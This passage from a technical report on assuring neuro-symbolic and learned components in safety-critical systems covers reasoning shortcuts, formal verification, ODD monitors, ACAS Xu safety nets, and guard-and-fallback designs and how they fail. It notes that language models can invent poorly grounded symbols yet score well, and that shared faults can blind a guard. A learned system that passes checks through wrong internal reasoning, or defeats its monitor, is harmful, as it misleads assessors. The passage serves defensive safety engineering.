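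Labelling takes work, so many researchers train the network through the rules instead, using only records of the final decision. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, does this by treating the predicates as uncertain. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the calculation. When each combination of predicates leads to exactly one decision, it comes down to

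P(decision) = sum of P(combination) over all combinations of predicate values that lead to the decision

Suppose the network gives valve C a probability of 0.9 of being open and valve D 0.8. The probability that exactly one is open, which would trigger the alarm, is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the record for that moment shows no alarm, training adjusts the network to raise the probability of "no alarm" from 0.74. A decision that contradicts the rules gets a probability of exactly zero, even on unfamiliar pictures. The calculation can take a lot of computing time, because twenty predicates have about a million combinations. DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a form that often needs far fewer steps, but some sets of rules remain intractable.

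The semantic loss uses the same sum, but only as a training penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + μ × (−log P(recorded decision))

In the example, the penalty is −log 0.74, or 0.30, times the weight μ. In operation, the trained network outputs the alarm directly, without using the rules. This makes it fast, but the rules are only a soft constraint, so the network may output valve C open, valve D closed and no alarm for the same picture.

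Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In their usual version, "and" means multiplication. If "C is open" has a truth of 0.9 and "D is open" has 0.8, then "C and D are open" has 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One drawback is that two formulas with the same logical meaning can get different values. "C is open and C is open" has a truth of 0.81, although it means the same as "C is open". The way an engineer phrases a rule can therefore affect what the network learns. The networks also use the rules in operation, when they pick the decision that best fits the most probable predicates.

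Abductive learning applies the rules backwards, from a known outcome to the readings that could explain it. If the record shows an alarm but the network reads valves C and D as open, the method looks for the nearest reading that would explain the alarm and trains the network on it. Here two readings are equally near, C closed or D closed, and if the method picks the wrong one, it trains the network on an incorrect label.

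A language model can also translate text into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, then works out what follows from the formulas.

| Coupling | Labels needed for training | Rules in operation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and reasoner, built separately | Every predicate | Reasoner applies them | Decision follows from the reported predicates |
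| DeepProbLog | Final decisions | Part of every calculation | No decision contradicts the rules |
| Semantic loss | Final decisions | Not used | None |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Final decisions | Select the best-fitting decision | Holds only if the most probable predicates are themselves consistent with the rules |
| Abductive learning | Final decisions | Reasoner applies them | No decision contradicts the rules |
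| Language model and solver | Often none from the plant | Solver applies the translated formulas | Conclusion follows from the formulas |

None of these guarantees covers the truth of the predicates.

### How errors pass through rules

Suppose the engineers extend the restart rule to five predicates, all of which must be true, and the network reads each one correctly 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all five readings are correct in about 90.4 percent of cases (0.98⁵). Without that assumption, the figure lies between 90 percent (if the errors never coincide) and 98 percent (if they always do).

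Assuming that the errors are independent does little harm here, because the result is close to the worst case. It does much more harm when two conditions are false and the system permits a restart only if the network misreads both. If the errors are independent, the network misreads both in at most 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, of such cases. If one dirty lens causes both errors, this can rise to 1 in 50.

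The effect of an error also depends on which conditions are actually true. If the network reads each condition with 98 percent accuracy and all five hold, any single misreading causes a wrong refusal, so up to 10 percent of these requests fail. The requirements allow 1 percent, and guaranteeing that without assuming independent errors requires each reading to be right at least 99.8 percent of the time. If exactly one condition is false, the system wrongly grants permission only when it misreads that condition, which happens in up to 2 percent of cases. The limit for the valves is 1 in 400, or 0.25 percent, so 98 percent accuracy misses both targets.

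The pattern reverses when a rule joins its conditions with "or". If an alarm sounds when any of five valves is out of position, misreading a single valve can cause a false alarm, but the alarm is missed only if the network misses every valve that is out of position. Engineers therefore need to know how often the network gets each predicate wrong when it is true and when it is false, and have to follow both error rates through the rules.

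The alarm on the standby line behaves differently because one misreading always changes the answer, while two cancel out. If each valve is misread independently 2 percent of the time, the alarm is right in 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08 percent of cases, including the 0.04 percent in which both readings are wrong. That share is negligible as long as the errors are random. However, a network trained only on alarm records can learn to misread both valves every time and still get the alarm right.

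### Reasoning shortcuts

If the network swaps open and closed for both valves, it still gets every alarm right. The trouble starts when the plant uses the same network with a new rule, "restart only if both valves are open":

| True position | Network's reading | Alarm | Restart permitted | Correct answer on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | Both closed | No, correctly | No | Yes |
| Only C open | Only D open | Yes, correctly | No | No |
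| Only D open | Only C open | Yes, correctly | No | No |
| Both closed | Both open | No, correctly | Yes | No |

The system now permits a restart exactly when both valves are closed. Training did not penalize the swap because it leaves the probability of an alarm unchanged. For example, where the intended network gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that the valves were open, the swapped one gives 0.1 and 0.2, and the probability of an alarm is still 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The two networks therefore score the same on every alarm record, including those the engineers held back for testing.

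This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system makes correct decisions using wrongly learned predicates. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes the same swap with handwritten zeros and ones. It also gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, which can confuse the two and still stop every time. If the car's network is then installed in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

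Engineers can count the shortcuts before training. A mapping assigns a reading to each true situation, and it fits the records if every reading leads to the right alarm. If the network processes the whole standby line at once, two readings lead to the right alarm in each of the four situations, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit the records. One is the intended mapping, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each valve from its own part of the picture, only the intended mapping and the swap remain. More alarm records would not rule out any more shortcuts, because the count already assumes that all four situations occur in training.

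For larger problems, Bortolotti and colleagues' program countrss estimates the number of shortcuts by counting the solutions of a logical formula. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, the alarm rule stays the same when open and closed are swapped. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, this approach checks whether the rules admit only the intended mapping, which is the main question for an assessor. A finding of no shortcuts holds only if the rules are right and the training data covers the situations included in the count.

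### What the experiments found

A count shows which shortcuts are possible, but not whether networks learn them. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) used DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks to train networks to work out whether the sum of three bits was odd or even. For each method, they kept 30 runs that had fitted the data almost perfectly. All of these runs had learned a shortcut, even though the training data included every combination of bits. When the researchers forced the network to treat each bit separately, none of the runs learned a shortcut.

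That remedy would not work for the standby line. If a network swaps 0 and 1 in all three bits, an odd sum becomes even, so training reveals the error. But with only two bits, swapping both leaves an odd sum odd and an even sum even, so training does not reveal it. A designer who relied on the published result for three inputs would miss the dangerous swap with two.

In a harder test, the networks had to add two handwritten digits but saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in training, each made up of two even or two odd digits. A network can misread both digits and still get the right sum, as when it reads a 4 and an 8 as a 5 and a 7. The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed and false reports on a scale from 0 to 100. The entropy term, added in training, encourages the network to use all ten digits about equally often.

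| Method | Sums | Digits | Digits, after adding digit labels | Digits, after adding labels and an entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 41.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.6 |

A score near zero is worse than guessing. The networks distinguished the digits but assigned them the wrong labels.

Handwritten digits are very different from plant data, so the results on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam pictures, deserve more weight. The system has to decide which of four driving actions are allowed, based on 21 predicates such as whether the road is clear. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for predicates. Part of that gap is due to the difficulty of the pictures rather than to shortcuts, since even a network trained directly on predicate labels scored only 60.3 for predicates. But training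 on the labels recovered the other 21 points, a loss that can't be seen in the action scores.

Shortcuts occur in more than one kind of model. The benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues contains eight tasks in arithmetic, logic and driving, most with generators for test cases unlike the training data. Their tests led them to conclude that learning good predicates is far from solved for both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends the analysis to systems that learn their rules along with their predicates. These systems have even more ways to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, since a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong predicate. The overview adds that predicate labels alone may then fail to recover the right rules. A safety-critical project therefore has good reason to write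 its rules down and keep them fixed during training.

Shortcuts do no harm where only the original decisions matter, as Marconato and colleagues say in the overview. The standby line could run for years with swapped valves and a perfect alarm record. But the swap can cause errors when the plant changes its rules, and a technician who goes to the valve named in an alarm will find it in the opposite position from the one reported.

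### Testing the remedies

Labelling the predicates does not always solve the problem, as the table shows. Labels barely helped two of the three methods until the researchers combined them with the entropy term, and the semantic loss stayed below 50 even then. On the driving task, labels raised DeepProbLog's predicate score from 39.4 to 60.5, but its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The network also learned errors in the labels, which wrongly marked the conditions for turning left as absent in many pictures.

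A few labels may be enough if they tie each predicate firmly to its intended meaning. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each new picture with labelled examples, called prototypes. According to the overview, one labelled example per predicate value can leave as few of the shortcuts counted above as labelling every picture would. This holds only if the network sees pictures with the same predicate value as similar and pictures with different values as clearly different. That is plausible for digits but doubtful for street scenes. The overview lists BDD-OIA as a case where prototypes did not remove all the shortcuts.

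For a plant with a few valves, the problem is easier than this literature suggests. Researchers avoid labels because labelling thousands of street scenes is expensive, but a technician can set valves C and D to all four combinations in a few minutes, and repeat this by day, by night and with a wet lens. The engineers should then train the predicates directly, and use end-to-end training only if it brings a measured benefit. They should still cover every combination, because a flexible network can fit the labelled situations and remain wrong in the others.

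Training on several tasks that share the same predicates can also remove shortcuts. In another experiment from 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the sums and products of digits. When trained on sums alone, a network using the semantic loss scored 99.5 on the answers and 0.0 on the digits. Its digit score was 76.1 with products alone and 99.8 with both tasks. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also scored at least 98 on the digits when trained on both tasks.

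However, it is easy to choose the wrong tasks. The overview gives an example with two training pairs, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, and wrongly claims that their sums and products leave only the intended reading. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 gets the same sums and products, because neither depends on the order. Adding a third task, whether the first digit is greater than the second, would remove the ambiguity. Since specialists can overlook a shortcut in an example with four digits, a plant's engineers should not rely on inspection to find them.

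A flow meter on the standby line could supply the second task without extra work, since water flows through two valves in a row only if both are open. This task rules out the swap. But if the network takes the whole picture as input, it can still confuse "only C open" with "only D open", which leaves three shortcuts. Reading each valve from its own part of the picture removes those as well.

Some remedies need neither labels nor further tasks. One is to require that a second network can reconstruct the picture from the predicates and some details of style. This prevents the first network from merging two different situations into one, but it does not catch the swapped valves, because open and closed remain distinct and only their names are swapped. Once labels are available, engineers can correct a consistent swap like this by renaming the predicates, but they cannot separate merged situations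 this way because the information needed to tell them apart is gone.

#### Making the network unsure

Where shortcuts remain, the system can at least indicate which predicates are doubtful. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks on the same decisions, rewards each for predicting different predicates from the earlier ones, and averages their outputs. On the standby line, one network might learn the intended reading and another the swap. Their average would be 0.5 for each valve, so a rule that requires 0.99 would not allow a restart.

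The researchers measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on sums of the digits 0 to 4. For DeepProbLog's digits, the gap fell from 0.69 to 0.37 on familiar pairs and from 0.87 to 0.38 on new ones. For the final sums on familiar pairs, it rose from 0.02 to 0.09. The predicates improved greatly, but a gap of 0.37 is still far too wide to rely on the probabilities as stated. They are more useful for choosing which pictures a person should label next, as the researchers also propose. The method needs about 5 to 10 networks, and training time grows with their number.

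Averaging the networks' outputs can also produce an alarm that neither output would trigger on its own. Suppose the alarm condition is that exactly one of two valves is open, and both are in fact open. One network classifies both as open and the other classifies both as closed, so the rule gives no alarm for either network. If the software keeps only the averages, 0.5 for each valve, and multiplies them as if they were independent, it calculates a probability of 0.5 that exactly one valve is open. To avoid this, the system has to apply the rules to each network's output before averaging, or store the probabilities of combinations of valve states.

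### What a formal proof covers

Testing checks a sample of pictures, whereas formal verification aims to prove a property for all pictures of a certain kind. Engineers express the property, the network and the rules as formulas, then use an automated reasoning program to search for a violation. For the rules alone, they only need to check all 27 combinations of the three restart conditions. A property such as "the system never permits a restart while valve B is open" is harder to state, because it has to apply to pictures and nobody can define an open valve in terms of pixels.

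Neuro-symbolic verification (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) avoids this problem by using a trained network as part of the specification. As Marconato and colleagues explain in the overview, that network defines "open" in the property. The proof then shows that the system refuses a restart whenever the defining network classifies valve B as open. If that network is wrong, the proof is still valid but isn't about the valve's actual state. In the worst case, the engineers train both networks on the same alarm records and both learn the swap. The verification then succeeds, and the system permits restarts with the valves closed. The defining network therefore needs its own labels and a separate test against real valves.

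Robustness is a more modest property, which Manginas and colleagues took up for probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems in 2025. It says that small changes to a picture, for example in brightness, do not change the decision. Suppose a verification program proves that, for all such changes to one picture of the standby line, the probability of being open stays between 0.90 and 0.97 for valve C and between 0.80 and 0.95 for valve D. The engineers now need the highest possible probability of an alarm. They can calculate it in two ways:

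- Bounding each part of the sum separately gives at most 0.97 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.289. This is quick, but no actual pair of probabilities reaches it, because it takes valve C's probability as 0.97 in one place and 0.90 in another.
- Trying all four pairs of extreme values gives a maximum of 0.26, when C is at 0.90 and D at 0.80.

With an alarm threshold of 0.27, only the slower calculation proves that the alarm stays off. That calculation tries every combination of extreme values, about a million for 20 predicates, so larger systems depend on the quick bounds. These never prove an unsafe case safe, but they also fail to prove many safe cases. Bounding the image network takes additional computation, which grows with the size of the network and its input images.

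A robustness proof also does not show that the original reading is correct. The swapped network can be robust because it misreads the valves in the same way at every brightness. The proof does not cover changes outside its stated range either, such as condensation on the lens.

### Translating text into logic

Language models attach predicates to words instead of pictures. Developers can use one before deployment to draft rules, which people then review. The risk is greater if the model translates text into formulas during operation, because nobody checks the formulas before they take effect. This happens, for example, when a model reads an operator's shift log and passes facts to the restart rules.

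The solver rejects a formula with a missing bracket, but it accepts one that is well formed but wrong and reasons validly from it. Suppose the manual says "Restart only if valve A is open", and the model turns this into "If valve A is open, a restart is permitted". The formula turns a necessary condition into a sufficient one, so the solver can prove that a restart is allowed even with the bypass open. If formulas use both "valve B" and "the bypass valve" for the same valve, the solver treats them as two valves and finds no contradiction when one is closed and the other open. The model may also drop a later event, turning the shift log entry "closed valve B, then reopened it to vent" into "valve B is closed".

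Final answers are a poor measure of such errors. In a hypothetical test, a model translates 200 sentences into formulas. The solver accepts 190 of them, and a reviewer finds that 171 of these have the right meaning. The other 19, or 10 percent of those accepted, are wrong, but the solver does not flag them. If the test checks only one yes-or-no answer per accepted formula, and a wrong formula gives the right answer half the time, the test misses about half of the wrong formulas and the system appears to be about 95 percent accurate.

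The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a similar real case. Stein and colleagues found in 2025 that language models asked to produce both the concepts and a program for a task can invent poorly grounded symbols and still reach high accuracy. Unlike a reasoning shortcut, this failure does not come from ambiguity created by a fixed rule, but it misleads an assessor who sees only the answers in the same way. The overview also cites findings that models that handle both images and text can fail to recognise some basic visual concepts. Asking such a model to label the valves would save the technician a few minutes but might introduce systematic errors into the training data.

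Restricting the model to a fixed list of approved predicates limits the harm from translation errors, because the software can reject unknown names such as "bypass valve". The software can also compare a drafted rule with a reviewed one by trying every combination of truth values for their predicates. Neither check detects when the model has misunderstood a log entry, so the developer has to treat each translated fact as an uncertain reading, measure its error rate separately, and propagate that rate through the rules as for any other uncertain reading.

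### An order for the tests

The early steps need no trained network and can save the expense of the later ones.

1. Write down which predicates have labels and count the mappings that fit the planned training data. If more than the intended one remains, add labels or tasks before training. For the standby line, this means pictures of all four valve combinations.
2. Give the reasoner true predicates entered by hand, including unknown values, and check every combination or, for large rule sets, prove the required properties. Any wrong decision at this stage comes from the rules.
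3. Change one predicate at a time and note when the decision changes. From this, calculate how often the network may misread each predicate when it is true and when it is false, first without assuming independence.
4. Test the network's predicates on newly labelled pictures that cover the whole operational design domain. Record complete combinations as well as single readings, because only these reveal that a dirty lens makes two predicates fail together.
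5. Retrain the network several times from different random starting points and compare the predicates on the same pictures. If the decisions agree but the predicates differ, there is a shortcut. Agreement proves little, since all the networks may have learned the same one.
6. Apply a rule that played no part in training. "Restart only if both valves are open" exposes the swap on the first picture with both valves closed.
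7. Prove robustness for pictures near the decision threshold, and record the permitted changes, the source of every predicate's definition and the cases in which the program reached no result.
8. If a language model translates text, have people check the meaning of its formulas on sentences from the plant. Report the rejected formulas and the silently wrong ones separately, and repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the vocabulary changes.
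9. Run the complete chain on the real plant with the heating off. Set the valves by hand, cover the lens, enter a misleading log entry, and compare each predicate and each decision with what the technician actually did.

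## Limiting the system's behaviour in operation

Even a thorough test of the whole chain misses some errors, because testers can only set up situations somebody has thought of. Engineers therefore also use guards and fallbacks to limit the harm these errors can do while the system runs.

### Guard, switch and fallback

In the usual arrangement, the learned function computes an output, a guard checks it, and a switch passes on either that output or the fallback's. *GURU* traces it to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a complex component runs the system most of the time, and a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified component when the system nears the edge of its safe range. Most of the safety argument then depends on the guard, the switch and the fallback, which engineers can usually verify by conventional methods. The switch is easy to neglect,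 but if it sticks on the learned function's output, the system will keep using that output even after the guard correctly rejects it.

The guard must act while the fallback can still reach a safe state. For a temperature limit, this means:

trip temperature + rate of rise × total delay + overshoot ≤ highest tolerable temperature

Suppose the pump in the invented cooling circuit stops and the flow meter freezes at its last reading of 5 kilograms per second. The predicted temperature stays at about 62 °C, so only the guard's thermometer in the vessel's water jacket can reveal the fault. Without fresh water, the vessel's 420 kilowatts heat the 500 kilograms in the jacket by 420 / (500 × 4.2) = 0.2 °C per second. The thermometer lags by 10 seconds, the guard takes 3 seconds to collect three readings above 90 °C, and the emergency water valve takes 15 seconds to open. In the 28 seconds after the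 water reaches 90 °C, it warms by another 5.6 °C. Heat stored in the metal adds 2 °C, so the water peaks at 97.6 °C, just below boiling.

If wear lengthens the valve's opening time to 30 seconds, the delay grows to 43 seconds and the temperature peaks at 100.6 °C, so the water boils even though the guard detected the fault correctly. The engineers could lower the trip temperature to 89 °C or less, and they should measure the opening time regularly. They could not use an operator as the fallback, because the water would warm by 12 °C in the minute a person might need to react.

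### What the guard checks

Some guards check whether the current conditions are within the operational design domain (ODD). If the flow in the invented circuit drops to 1.5 kilograms per second, half the lowest value in the correction network's ODD, the guard switches the network off and the system relies on the heat balance alone. Such a guard can act before the network makes an error, but it cannot react to conditions that nobody measures, such as antifreeze in the coolant.

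Other guards check the output, so they can catch an error whatever its cause, provided the output looks wrong. While the vessel gives off heat, the water cannot leave colder than it entered, so a guard can reject any prediction below the inlet temperature. It can also reject a prediction that jumps by 4 °C while all the readings stay steady. The 5 °C limit on the correction needs no such check, because the engineers built it into the network.

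A guard can also act on a predicted temperature. When the flow drops to 1.5 kilograms per second, the heat balance gives 40 + 420 / (1.5 × 4.2) = 106.7 °C, and the guard can trip at once. The measured temperature, starting from 60 °C, would take almost six minutes to reach 90 °C. This early warning depends on the accuracy of the flow reading and the equation. The guard should also not depend on the component it guards. If the heat balance gives 94 °C and the network wrongly subtracts 5, a guard that uses the corrected prediction of 89 °C does not trip. The guard should therefore use the heat balance with a fixed allowance for the pump's heat.

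### Deriving the limits of the ODD from data

Experts can write down the range of each parameter, but they often struggle to say which combinations are normal. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the limits from recorded operation instead. Each recorded condition gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The method combines these scores as follows:

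total score = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

If two records give a new condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest are too far away to matter, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its total reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold with conformal prediction, the method described earlier for error margins, so that at most a chosen share of conditions like those in the records are wrongly excluded. If engineers also have examples that must lie outside the ODD, the program narrows the influence of nearby records until those examples score low enough.

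The method follows irregular shapes much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the records. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of held-out points from a region that the researchers had deliberately excluded, compared with 4.2 percent for the new method. The new method's rate fell to 0.55 percent once it had examples from the region.

The researchers also tested the method on simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which the true ODD was known, and set a limit of 10 percent false exclusions. More than 99 percent of the conditions the method accepted were inside the ODD, but it accepted only 59 percent of the valid test conditions for vertical avoidance and 46 percent for horizontal avoidance. The 10 percent limit applies to conditions like those in the records, whereas half of the test conditions were spread evenly over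 slightly widened parameter ranges, including large areas that the recorded flights did not cover.

Christensen and colleagues propose using the score as a monitor, with graded warnings as it falls, but they have not tested this in operation. They also warn that the limits show where data are dense, which differs from where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that occurs often in the records stays inside the ODD. The reverse problem could be worse for a collision-avoidance function, because dangerous encounters are rare and a monitor built from ordinary flights might switch the function off just when the pilot needs it.

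For the invented circuit, even the 10 percent budget would be too high. With 50 restart requests a year, the monitor could wrongly refuse about five, while the requirements allow one wrong refusal in 100 from all causes together. Lowering the budget to 1 percent requires at least 99 held-out records, or about two years of restarts, and still leaves no allowance for wrong refusals by the rest of the system.

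### The collision-avoidance case

The best-documented guard around a neural network comes from aviation. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of possible mid-air collisions and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also gives turning advice such as "weak left" or "strong right". Engineers calculated the best advice in advance from a mathematical model of encounters and stored the results in a large table. The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. A heavily thinned table for turning advice still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

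A neural network can reproduce most of such a table in far less space. Pagetti (2023), in slides on the project, reports that networks proposed at Stanford cut the size from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. But a network can give wrong advice where the table was right. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults. Their program could prove selected properties of early ACAS Xu networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a verification that followed the aircraft and the advice through whole encounters and found the compressed version of an early prototype unsafe.

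Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, tried to compress the tables without losing safety. They divided the possible encounters into boxes bounded by the table's own grid values. For each box, they used a verification program to try to prove that any advice the network could give there was consistent with the table. Where the proof failed, they kept the table entries for that box in a "safety net". In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the encounter is not there. The network may have been right in some of the boxes without a proof, but the only drawback of keeping those entries is the extra memory they use.

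This design doesn't need to recognise errors as they happen, which is the hardest part of building a guard. Before the first flight, the engineers find every box where the network might be wrong, and the system falls back on the original table in those boxes. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues later set out the certification argument in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022).

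The 2021 study *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* covered a small part of the problem. It fixed both aircraft's speeds and the time to closest approach, which left 304,000 boxes. In the two best configurations, the networks agreed with the table in about 95 percent of cases. The stored table entries took up at most 162 kilobytes, but the networks needed 122 and 218 megabytes, far more than the 3 megabytes that Pagetti's slides give for the Stanford networks.

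#### The 2026 version

In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* presented the first safety nets for collision-avoidance networks that others can download and reproduce. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. They ran the networks on every point of the advice table's grid and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. They trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is legitimate here because the networks only have to memorise a finite table, though it would normally be a serious mistake.

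| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

For VCAS, the networks alone agree with the table at 97.77 percent of grid points and would give the wrong advice at the remaining 800,000 or so. With the stored corrections, the combined system agrees with the table at every grid point.

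The paper describes the memory saving as almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. However, it compares the totals with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS table, and the tables it compressed are much smaller. The last row of the table above follows from the grid sizes, because one byte per grid point is enough to store the advice, and the order of the bytes can show which point each belongs to. Such a plain table would take less memory than either safety net as built, and it would need no network.

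The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total for VCAS to 20 MiB, which is less than the plain table. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the plain table. Compression may be more useful for the full-scale ACAS Xu, which the researchers put at about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system. But the networks would have to learn much more complicated advice, and nobody has shown how many corrections they would need. The researchers call the result a demonstration of the method and warn against using it to estimate the size of a certified system.

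Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, and the safety nets took less than 0.06 milliseconds per answer, though they ran on a powerful workstation, not on aircraft hardware.

The gaps in the guarantee matter more than memory use. The guarantee covers only grid points, and the system treats any other encounter as if it were at the nearest one. For example, two adjacent grid values for distance are 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so an aircraft 51,000 feet away is treated as 48,000 feet away. The original tables interpolate between grid points, and the boxes used by Damour and colleagues covered the space between them. HCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to about 1,000 feet per second. A system that copies a table exactly also reproduces any bad advice in it.

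The method works only where a complete table of correct answers exists. The restart rules in the invented circuit have a table of 27 rows, which is small enough to use directly. Nobody can list every possible picture of a valve, so the image network has no such table and needs a guard that can catch errors nobody has found in advance.

### A rules engine in front of every action

*GURU* places such a guard in front of software agents that set up simulations and support operators. Learned models propose an action, and a rules engine checks it and its predicted effect before the action reaches a tool or a machine. The rules cover units, permitted ranges, preconditions and safety limits, and a good score on another measure cannot compensate for a broken limit. Where several limits interact, a solver checks whether the action can satisfy them all. If an action breaks a rule, the engine may block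 it, lower its priority, start a fallback or refer it to a person, depending on the severity.

The evidence that the engine helps comes from an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component and measure what changes. The system generated the grids on which a program calculates the airflow around an aircraft. With the full system, the grid was fine enough to capture the thin layer of air next to the aircraft on 98 percent of its surface, compared with 85 percent without the symbolic rules. The test used 312 aircraft surfaces and averaged three repetitions.

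*GURU* later calls this 13-point difference a drop in compliance, which could mislead readers thinking of safety rules. The test measured the quality of simulation grids, not how many dangerous actions the engine stopped or how many safe ones it blocked. Removing the learned representation or the learned planner caused larger drops, of 23 and 18 points respectively. The paper acknowledges that the ablation used an older grid generator and that nobody has repeated it on the current one.

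In a separate test, the current workflow attempted 100 simulations of unfamiliar aircraft shapes, once each. Of these, 92 finished and 74 reached a stable solution, compared with under 1 percent for the earlier workflow. The improvement came from a new grid generator, which raised the rate to 39 percent with randomly chosen settings, and from choosing the settings with machine learning. The test did not isolate the effect of the rules engine, and the researchers did not record how many different shapes it included.

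An independent check can catch a learned model's mistakes. In an earlier set of simulations, a learned model gave one simulation a 90 percent chance of success, but it failed. Running the solver exposed the mistake and took some computing time. In a reactor, the check would have to come before the action. *GURU* describes its reactor guard as a research target, and its general check for unfamiliar inputs does not yet exist on every agent.

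In the paper's simulations of aircraft teams, the controller weighed the distance between aircraft against other objectives instead of enforcing a hard limit. Further training raised the share of successful simulations from 56 to 70 percent, but it also raised the share with a collision from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. The paper proposes a hard, independently checked limit on separation as the next step, so the size of any improvement is still unknown.

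### When one fault defeats both network and guard

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, and the guard misses 1 in 100 of these errors. If the guard's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, a dangerous output gets through once in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of the network's errors come from a sensor fault that also prevents the guard from detecting them. These errors occur once in 10,000 demands, or 10 in 100,000, and the guard misses all of them. It still misses 1 in 100 of the other errors, which adds 0.9 in 100,000. The total is 10.9 in 100,000, about eleven times the first estimate, although neither component's specification has changed.

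The general formula is

rate = p × (c + (1 − c) × m)

where p is the network's error rate, c the share of its errors that also blind the guard, and m the share of the remaining errors that the guard misses. The formula shows where further work would pay off. Making the guard ten times better at catching the other errors (m = 0.001) only reduces the total from 1.09 to 1.01 in 10,000. Cutting the shared errors from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces it to about 0.2 in 10,000.

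If engineers measure the guard's miss rate by feeding it wrong network outputs while all the sensors work, they measure m but learn nothing about c. They should also list everything the network and the guard share, including sensors, power supplies, clocks, software libraries and equations. They can then make each one fail in turn and record whether the guard still reacts. Someone may also tamper with the sensor, in which case past failure rates are little help in estimating c.

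Two identical copies of a guard protect against a broken circuit board but not against a mistake in the program. *GURU* cites a 2026 study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, in which software faults shared by every copy are the main concern for common-cause failure and using different designs is the established defence. This is a reason to check the flow meter in the invented example against the pump's power, as proposed earlier, rather than add a second meter of the same make, which could suffer from the same deposits.

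### False interventions

A guard that reacts to every small irregularity misses little, but it can stop a plant so often that the plant becomes unusable. Suppose a guard in the invented circuit takes one reading per second, and a brief electrical disturbance makes one reading in a million falsely high. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a guard that trips on a single high reading would cause about 32 false trips a year. If each trip stops the plant for 12 hours, the plant loses 384 hours, or 4.4 percent of the year.

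The guard in the timing example trips only after three high readings in a row, which filters out nearly all isolated disturbances. The water warms by another 0.4 °C during the two extra seconds, so the engineers have to include them in the timing calculation. Requiring three readings doesn't help when a loose connector produces a long run of false readings. Adding a second thermometer and tripping only when both read high would help, but then one thermometer stuck at a low value could prevent a necessary trip. Plants often use three sensors and act when any two agree, which still works if one sensor reads falsely high or low.

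The switch also needs a rule for returning control. If the guard handed control back as soon as the water fell below 90 °C, the heating could restart and trip again within minutes. A lower return limit, such as 70 °C, prevents this. An operator should find out why the guard intervened before it hands control back.

### When the fallback is unsafe

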